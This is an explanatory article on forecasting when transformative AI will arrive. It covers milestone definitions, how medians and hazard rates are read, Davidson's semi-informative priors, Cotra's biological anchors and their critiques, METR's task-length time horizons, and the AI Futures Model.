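# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive: medians, Kurzweil's dates, and the condition that no other catastrophe comes first

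## What is being forecast, and what does a median date say?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability or effect. The most far-reaching concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London, and most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*). Today's forecasts, which differ by decades, come from surveys of AI researchers, prediction platforms and markets, small groups that build mathematical models, and individuals such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

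That spread comes partly from real disagreement about how fast the technology will move. It also arises because forecasters use the same name for different events, or quote a single year to summarize a wide range of possible dates.

### The milestones

The narrowest milestone in common use, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), concerns a single occupation. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. An AI could meet this test without any skill at law or medicine. The milestone matters to forecasters because AI that can do AI research may speed up the development of better AI.

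The same group uses a broader milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) specifies that such a system, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed test for it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mainly use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also list several other definitions. One scores a system on ten domains of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory,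 and GPT-5 scored 57%. Another requires AI that forms and pursues complex goals of its own, and a third requires AI that automates nearly all of AI research and development. A system could meet one of these definitions years before it met the others, or never meet the others at all. For this reason, the AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term and forecasts its own narrower milestones instead.

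High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the best-known survey of AI researchers. Respondents were told that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks, such as sitting on a jury, for which being human is an advantage in itself. On a plain reading, "every task" includes manual work, so a system that could do any remote job but could not wire a new house would not qualify.

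HLMI does not mean the same thing in every survey. The wording above comes from a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), kept that wording for one group of respondents but asked another about "human-level" machine intelligence, defined as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person in the job. An older definition requires only that a system carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Comparing "HLMI dates" from different surveys may therefore mean comparing forecasts for "all", "nearly all" and "most" human work.

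In the survey, full automation of labour means the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' answers put it 69 years after HLMI, a gap that Grace and colleagues could not explain. It is hard to see why it would come so much later, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Transformative AI does not fit on this ladder, because its definition concerns consequences. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defines it by the comparison with the two revolutions and then gives three more concrete routes, any one of which would do:

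- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size;
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages;
- a technology that is itself centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main driver of such a transition.

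Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than AGI or HLMI. An AI that greatly accelerated science but was useless at most other work could qualify, so transformative AI might arrive before AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead count AI as transformative if it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes several levels of transformation.

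### Capability, deployment and transformation

All these milestones except transformative AI describe what machines can do, whether or not anyone has put them to use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often conflate. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people have built that capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

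The gaps between the stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first installations by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues cite that history but doubt that AI must follow it, since software spreads through data centres almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. Still, distinguishing the stages reconciles some forecasts that seem to conflict, since a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

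Even specialists can easily confuse the stages. Sarma and colleagues write that the survey's estimate for full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have answered about adoption anyway.

Transformative AI is defined by the third stage, but forecasts of it often date an earlier point. Open Philanthropy explained, in a note on its use of the term, that it meant the time by which developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" a transformation. It compared this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been all but certain by 1810 although most of them came later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related distinction between the first system with a given ability,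 the first effects in the physical world, and a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. A forecaster could consistently put these dates several years apart.

### From a distribution to a date

Once the event is defined, a forecast spreads probability over the dates when it might happen. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 80% by the end of 2060. The remaining 20% is split equally between later dates and "never". These numbers are invented, but forecasts typically have this lopsided shape, with a long tail of later dates.

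| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% | about 5% |
| 2029–2033 | 40% | 50% | about 11% |
| 2034–2060 | 30% | 80% | about 3% |
| After 2060 | 10% | approaches 90% | falls towards zero |
| Never | 10% | | |

The cumulative probability is the probability that the event has happened by a given date. It can only rise or stay level as the date moves later. A percentile is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches a given level. Here the 10% date is the end of 2028, and the 50% date, or median, is the end of 2033. This forecaster has no 90% date, because they assign a 10% probability to the event never happening, so the cumulative probability approaches 90% without reaching it.

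A forecaster may also give a probability for just one date. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% probability of transformative AI within twenty years. That sets a minimum probability for 2036 but barely constrains the median date.

The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In the example, 40 percentage points of probability fall from 2029 through 2033, an average of eight points a year. The hazard rate is higher than 8% because only 90 points remain at the start of 2029, and the remainder shrinks every year. The constant yearly rate that takes 90 down to 50 in five years is 1 − (50/90)^(1/5), or about 11%. After 2033 the rate drops to about 3%. This forecaster thinks that the present approach to AI will probably succeed by the early 2030s if it is going to succeed soon, and that a failure by then would point to some obstacle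 that could take decades to clear.

A median of 2033 means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. At an 11% hazard rate, 2033 itself gets only about 6% of the probability, so the median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive that year.

Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast when AI would automate all coding at a leading AI project, giving a 10% date of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90% date of 2085. His median was five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date. Lifland's forecasts have since moved much earlier. By November 2026, he and his co-authors all thought a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, was likely to arrive in 2027.

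### Why forecasters quote the median

The mean, which is what most people understand by an average, is infinite or undefined if a forecaster gives any probability to "never", as the short explainer *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* sets out. To take a mean, one multiplies each possible waiting time by its probability and adds up the results. If "never" has a probability of 10%, entering it as a thousand years adds a hundred years to the mean, and entering it as a million years adds a hundred thousand. No finite number is the right one to enter. The median does not have this problem, because it depends only on where the curve crosses 50%. It stays the same whether the later half of the probability lies in 2050, in 2500 or nowhere. A forecaster has no median date only if they think "never" is more likely than not.

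One fix is to average over only the futures in which AGI arrives. This conditional mean is finite in the example, but it depends on the part of the forecast that people know least about. If the probability is spread evenly within each period and the post-2060 share ends in 2100, the conditional mean falls in late 2041, about eight years after the median. If that share runs to 2200 instead, the mean moves to 2047, even though the forecaster's views about the next thirty years are the same.

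The same thing happens when researchers average survey answers across people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 how many years it would be before various shares of paid human tasks could be automated. For a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of them, the median of the respondents' 50% dates was 50 years away and the mean was 106. A minority with very distant dates pulled the mean up, even though the researchers had excluded answers beyond 5,000 years, which they treated as "never".

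Leaving such answers out also has a drawback. Both this survey and the one by Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that always rise to 100% eventually. Such a curve can only represent a respondent who thinks the event may never happen as someone who expects a very long wait.

The median is unaffected by the tail, but it is also unaffected by how probability is spread before the midpoint, which is a weakness. An engineer might believe that AGI must wait for computing hardware that factories cannot supply until the early 2030s, and give it 3% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033 and 95% by the end of 2038. A colleague who believes that current methods will either succeed very soon or stall might give 35% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033 and only 60% by 2050. Both would report "2033", but the colleague's probability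 for the end of 2029 is more than ten times the engineer's, a difference that matters most to anyone with a decision to make before 2030.

A disagreement can also sound larger than it is. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. The two forecasts are on opposite sides of 50% for 2027, but their medians are probably no more than a year or so apart.

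Many forecasts also assume conditions that the headline date leaves out, such as that no catastrophe interrupts research or that nobody deliberately slows it down. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had not been clear about this, and it now says its dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

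## How can a distribution be built for an event that has never happened?

An insurer can count past fires to estimate how likely a house is to burn down, but AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have to take their numbers from something else. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy did this in 2020 and 2021. Tom Davidson used the track record of ambitious research in general, and Ajeya Cotra used the amount of computation brains perform. Both tried to build a distribution without judging how close AI systems at the time were to AGI.

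### Years of research as failed trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether it has produced AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

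The calculation treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The chance of success, p, is unknown but the same in every trial. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same set-up to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If it has risen on each of N days, and every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, that probability is (N+1)/(N+2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the observed record.

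If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed trial for AGI, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

That figure is too high because the rule starts from an absurd position. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which should not matter. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability based on evidence about how hard such projects usually are.

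Write the first-trial probability as 1/v, so that Laplace's rule has v = 2. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(v+n). (This assumes what Davidson calls one "virtual success", a setting that controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Halving it makes little difference to the cases below with a low first-trial probability.) To get the chance that the next m years all fail, one multiplies the chances of failure for each year, and nearly everything cancels:

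(v+n−1)/(v+n) × (v+n)/(v+n+1) × … × (v+n+m−2)/(v+n+m−1) = (v+n−1)/(v+n+m−1)

From the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, n is 64 and m is 16.

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 65/81 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 113/129 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 163/179 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 363/379 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1063/1079 | 1.5% |

If the first-trial probability is 1/v, there is a 50% chance of success within the first v−1 trials. Choosing 1/300 therefore amounts to thinking in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2255. Someone who expected to wait that long would not be very surprised by 64 years of failure, which lower the hazard rate only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. Within this framework, anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance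 of arriving by 2036 must have believed before the research began that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Which past cases are similar enough?

Most of the result therefore depends on v. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He thinks the most informative class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading of that record gives a first-trial probability of 1/50. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and AGI may be unusually hard, so his conservative reading is 1/300.

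The other reference classes mostly supply upper limits. If only two technologies in history have transformed work and society as AGI might, the yearly chance should be below about 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were also trying to build perhaps ten other transformative technologies, and a high yearly chance for each would imply that implausibly many will succeed, which suggests a limit of about 1/100. Mathematicians resolve roughly 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, centered on 1/300, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

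The reference classes are weak, as they would be in any forecast of this kind. The best data concern mathematical conjectures, which Davidson thinks resemble AGI least, and the most relevant class has eleven hand-picked members. No rule determines which classes belong on the list. Reviewers of the report suggested hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Forecasters who group AGI with alchemy will get a tiny probability, much smaller than if they had grouped it with powered flight, though the formula is applied correctly in both cases.

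The starting date matters less if earlier years are given less weight. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so one could start counting in 5000 BC. At one trial a year, that would cut the probability for 2036 to about 0.2%. But a year in the ancient world brought far less technical progress than a year in the twentieth century, so Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress. The years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, and first-trial probabilities in his preferred range give a probability of 1% to 5% for 2036.

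A more obvious flaw is that the model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI. Davidson tries a version in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, each with its own series of trials. If the chance of success within the first century stays the same, this version moves probability from the early decades to later ones. The central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 5% with two breakthroughs and to 7% with a hundred. So the flaw has little effect on this estimate, provided one has no view about how many of the breakthroughs have already happened.

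### Counting researchers and computers instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2019 than in 1959. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever devoted to AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would give the same results as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. By that measure, AI was completing trials faster than a typical field, which raises the central estimate for 2036 to 8%.

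Trials accumulate even faster if each one is a 1% increase in compute, the amount of computation used in the largest AI training run to date. Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that spending on the largest run, about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, would reach either $100 million or $100 billion. His central estimate on this basis is 15%. Part of the increase in his estimate comes from counting trials from a later date. If AGI was out of reach until developers could afford roughly the computing power of a brain, earlier failures are not evidence about what happens afterwards.

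Davidson's headline figure is a weighted average of these models' forecasts. In the central case, the models based on years, researchers and compute each start with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. The weights then shift according to how well each model predicted the lack of AGI up to 2020. For example, if someone starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weights after 64 failures are about 7%, 36% and 56%.

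The central mixture gives a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so it has no median date this century. Sceptical inputs, with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and no weight on compute, give 1% by 2036. Optimistic inputs, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and most of the weight on a start in 2000, give 18%. Davidson set the weights by intuition, and that range roughly shows how much the answer depends on such choices.

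### Biological anchors

Davidson's isolated observer knows how much compute AI research uses, but not how much AGI would need. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate that amount and then asked when somebody could afford it. The target is a "transformative model", a single trained system that would amount to transformative AI when run in many copies. The research group Epoch AI has published a step-by-step account of the calculation.

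Cotra first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so she asks how much computation it took to "train" a brain. That question can be read in several ways, and she calls each answer an anchor.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. At about 10^15 operations a second, the total is roughly 10^24 operations. Kurzweil's dates also rest on an estimate of the brain's operations per second. Taken literally, the lifetime total would have given AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft, a good chance of being transformative. Machines people build are also usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra therefore puts the median for this anchor higher, at about 10^28. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous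 system since the first neurons. She assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, and arrives at 10^41.

Most of her weight goes to three neural network anchors, which ask what it would take to train a network that runs on about as much computing power as a brain. The formula is:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second (three or four words, for a reader). Cotra uses about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. D is the number of horizons that training requires. It grows with the number of the network's adjustable parameters, which she puts at around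 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

The horizon is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback on nearly every word, while one learning to plan as people do might need feedback on projects that last for years. Cotra thinks anything from one subjective second to several years is plausible, and because the horizon multiplies everything else, that range alone shifts the answer by many powers of ten. A last anchor, based on the genome, assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but a very long horizon.

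| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for the three neural network anchors together |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are much too low | | 10% |

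The rest of the calculation estimates how much compute developers can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years until they had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

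Together, the long-run rates multiply affordable effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 2.5 a year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and the middle neural network anchor is a hundred billion times higher. At that rate, closing the gap would take roughly 28 years, until 2048. Cotra's full calculation, which covers all the anchors, gave probabilities of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

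Her alternative inputs gave very different answers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her best guess for 2036 was 18%, her conservative estimate was 2% and her aggressive one was 45%. The conservative median was 2090.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In early 2026 she put a 10% probability on the near-full automation of AI research by the end of that year, and a few weeks later she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

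### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach altogether, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026). Yudkowsky did not believe the anchors measured anything relevant. Averaging several estimates cancels out errors only if each is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, and there is little reason to think the computation inside ancient worms is related to how much an engineer needs to build AI.

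Yudkowsky also expected a new method to make the calculation obsolete. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, but a forecast based on steady improvements to the methods of 1900 would have missed the reason. He argued that deep learning, the method behind current AI, would either succeed fairly soon or need until the 2050s. In the second case, researchers would have decades to look for a better method and would probably find one. Both possibilities point to a date earlier than Cotra's median.

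In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued on behalf of Open Philanthropy that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make, about how transformative AI would come about and how the report's compute estimates related to an overall forecast. Training one enormous model with 2020 algorithms is a brute-force route. Epoch AI suggests treating the date when that route becomes affordable as a soft upper limit on the arrival date, since a better route could only make it earlier.

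Cotra had made a similar point. She thought her model gave too much probability to the near future, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too little to later years, because researchers would probably have found other paths by then. Both sides agreed that new methods would bring transformative AI sooner than the model predicted. They disagreed about how much sooner, and about whether a model with such a large gap should influence anyone's median.

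Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the forecast's elaborate structure hid how much it depended on one or two inputs, above all the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist also noted briefly that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress had very little support, which turned out to matter more than the main argument.

### What has happened since

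Cotra was right that more compute would keep producing more capable systems, which was far from obvious in 2020. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were also close. Her largest error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but according to Alexander's retrospective, which draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox with Epoch AI's data, they had been getting about three times as efficient each year.

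Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 developers could match a well-known 2012 system with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a goal that nobody has reached. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy gains remain.

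Alexander estimates that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year overall, presumably because they allowed for the rapid rise in spending up to 2025. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. At that rate, the hundred-billion-fold gap between GPT-3 and the middle anchor closes in less than eleven years. Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. When Crox put the newer growth rates into it, the result was 2030.

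Cotra's distribution should have been wide enough to cover an error of this size, but it gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out a likely reason. The model had a wide distribution for the compute needed but used single values for key rates of progress, and a small mistake in a yearly rate compounds over decades.

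Yudkowsky's argument was more accurate about the date, but Alexander finds that no new paradigm had appeared by early 2026 and that deep learning produced results sooner than Cotra expected. He notes one break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began training models to use much more computation on each question before answering, but he considers it too small to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. That is debatable, because it changed how much ability a given amount of training compute produces, and Cotra's whole method depends on that relationship.

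The growth in effective compute also allows a rough test of the anchors. At 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 onwards, the largest training runs of 2026 would be equivalent to about 4.5 × 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5%, but only about one two-hundredth of the lowest neural network anchor. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, then either most of the anchors were far too high or algorithms have improved much faster than threefold a year. It is hard to tell which, because researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to reach the same performance. A defender of Cotra could add that her forecast was about a model that could transform the world, which is different from automating AI research.

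Davidson's forecast is harder to test, because an event given an 8% probability could happen or not without proving the forecast wrong. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version with v = 300 counts six more failures, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. Over the same six years, most specialists moved their dates much closer. The calculation counts those years only as "not yet AGI", regardless of what AI systems learned to do in them. Davidson had listed among the framework's weaknesses that it leaves out evidence about how near AGI is and how fast research is approaching it.

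### What these priors are still good for

Neither method now gives a date that a forecaster should simply adopt. Karnofsky made a more modest case for Cotra's work in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Even assuming slow algorithmic progress, as she did, the model gave nearly even odds of transformative AI by 2050, which made it hard to dismiss the subject as one for a later century.

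Another advantage of Cotra's model was that she had written down each assumption separately, so Crox could replace the ones that had failed and see how far the date moved. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups routinely test the assumptions behind compute-based forecasts and compare the predictions with results, as happens with climate models.

Someone who wants to take recent progress into account can start from Davidson's prior and work out how strong the evidence has to be. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50% requires evidence about twelve times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Starting from 18%, a factor of five is enough, and starting from 1%, it takes a factor of 99. Two people who react in the same way to recent AI systems can therefore still reach very different probabilities if one started from a comparison with powered flight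 and the other from a comparison with alchemy.

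## How do forecasters work from measured trends in AI ability?

Other forecasters start from tests of what AI systems can do, which Davidson and Cotra did not use. They fit a trend to repeated measurements of ability and extend it to the level at which they expect the milestone to arrive. The measurements they use most come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

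### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

It is hard to know what a benchmark score of 70% means for real work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed, for METR, grading tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length that it completes in 80% of them.

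METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures AI ability. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to estimate each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles.

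GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum user's notes in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance means even odds, so the odds fell fourfold over about 2.5 doublings of task length. Each doubling therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.57. On this curve, GPT-5 would have a 36% chance of success on a task of four and a half hours, which is about twice its 50% horizon.

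A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so two hours is what a new hire or a freelancer would need. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

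### How fast the horizon is growing

The measured pace depends on where the trend line starts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that enlarged the task set to 228 tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. METR rounds the first figure to seven months.

The 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to a little over 3 hours for the best model METR had measured by May 2026. That is nearly three doublings in nine months, but some of the growth came from the new task set, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the new tasks raised its 80% horizon by the same proportion, the doubling time was about four months.

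A tenfold increase in task length may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that starts with GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, includes that easy stretch, but the fast pace continued beyond it. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 3.7 months.

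A more immediate problem in 2026 was that METR ran out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

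*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents a new version of METR's time horizon plot, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months. Models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

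### Reading off a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, the horizon at which AI could do the job in question. Suppose the threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, at 80% reliability. That is about 54 times the May 2026 horizon, so reaching it takes log₂(54) = 5.75 doublings. AI would reach it in 23 months, in April 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or in 40 months, in September 2029, if it doubles every seven.

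| Threshold (80% horizon) | Doublings from May 2026 | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |

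An error in the doubling time changes the forecast date much more than an error of the same proportion in the threshold. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, AI reaches the one-month threshold 17 months later. With a four-month doubling time, the threshold would have to be about twenty times higher to cause the same delay.

Forecasters know the pace much better than they know the threshold. METR's doubling times differ by a factor of about two, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that they changed by less than 10% after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in those estimates could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that error alone would move a forecast date by about five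 months.

Choosing the threshold is harder still, because no measurement of the pace could settle it. Raising the threshold from one month to three years adds 21 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, about as much as switching from METR's fastest doubling time to its slowest adds to the one-month date. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also raises the possibility that no finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

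The choice of threshold matters less if the doublings are getting faster. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would reach the one-month threshold after about 18 months, the three-year threshold after 27, and infinity after 40. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether to expect this. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The faster doublings since 2024 could be the start of such a curve or a one-time change of pace.

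### How the AI Futures Model works

A straight line on METR's plot also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, to include that.

The model's main inputs are projections of a leading AI company's resources: human staff and computing power for training, experiments, and running AI workers. The main quantity it tracks is effective compute, defined here as training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

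The model then works through a loop. Coding labour from human and AI programmers, together with computing power for experiments, determines how many experiments the company can run. How much it learns from them depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The research raises software efficiency, and therefore effective compute, which makes the next AI systems better at coding and eventually at research. Each gain in efficiency takes more research than the one before.

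If a doubling of software efficiency increases research output by more than the next doubling requires, the doublings come faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of computer chips. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. If each doubling increases output by less than the next one requires, progress slows unless the AI company keeps adding chips or people.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original version of the model used METR's time horizon only for this milestone. The forecasters picked the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need and estimated how much effective compute would produce that horizon. After this milestone, the model tracks research taste up to the superhuman AI researcher and then Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

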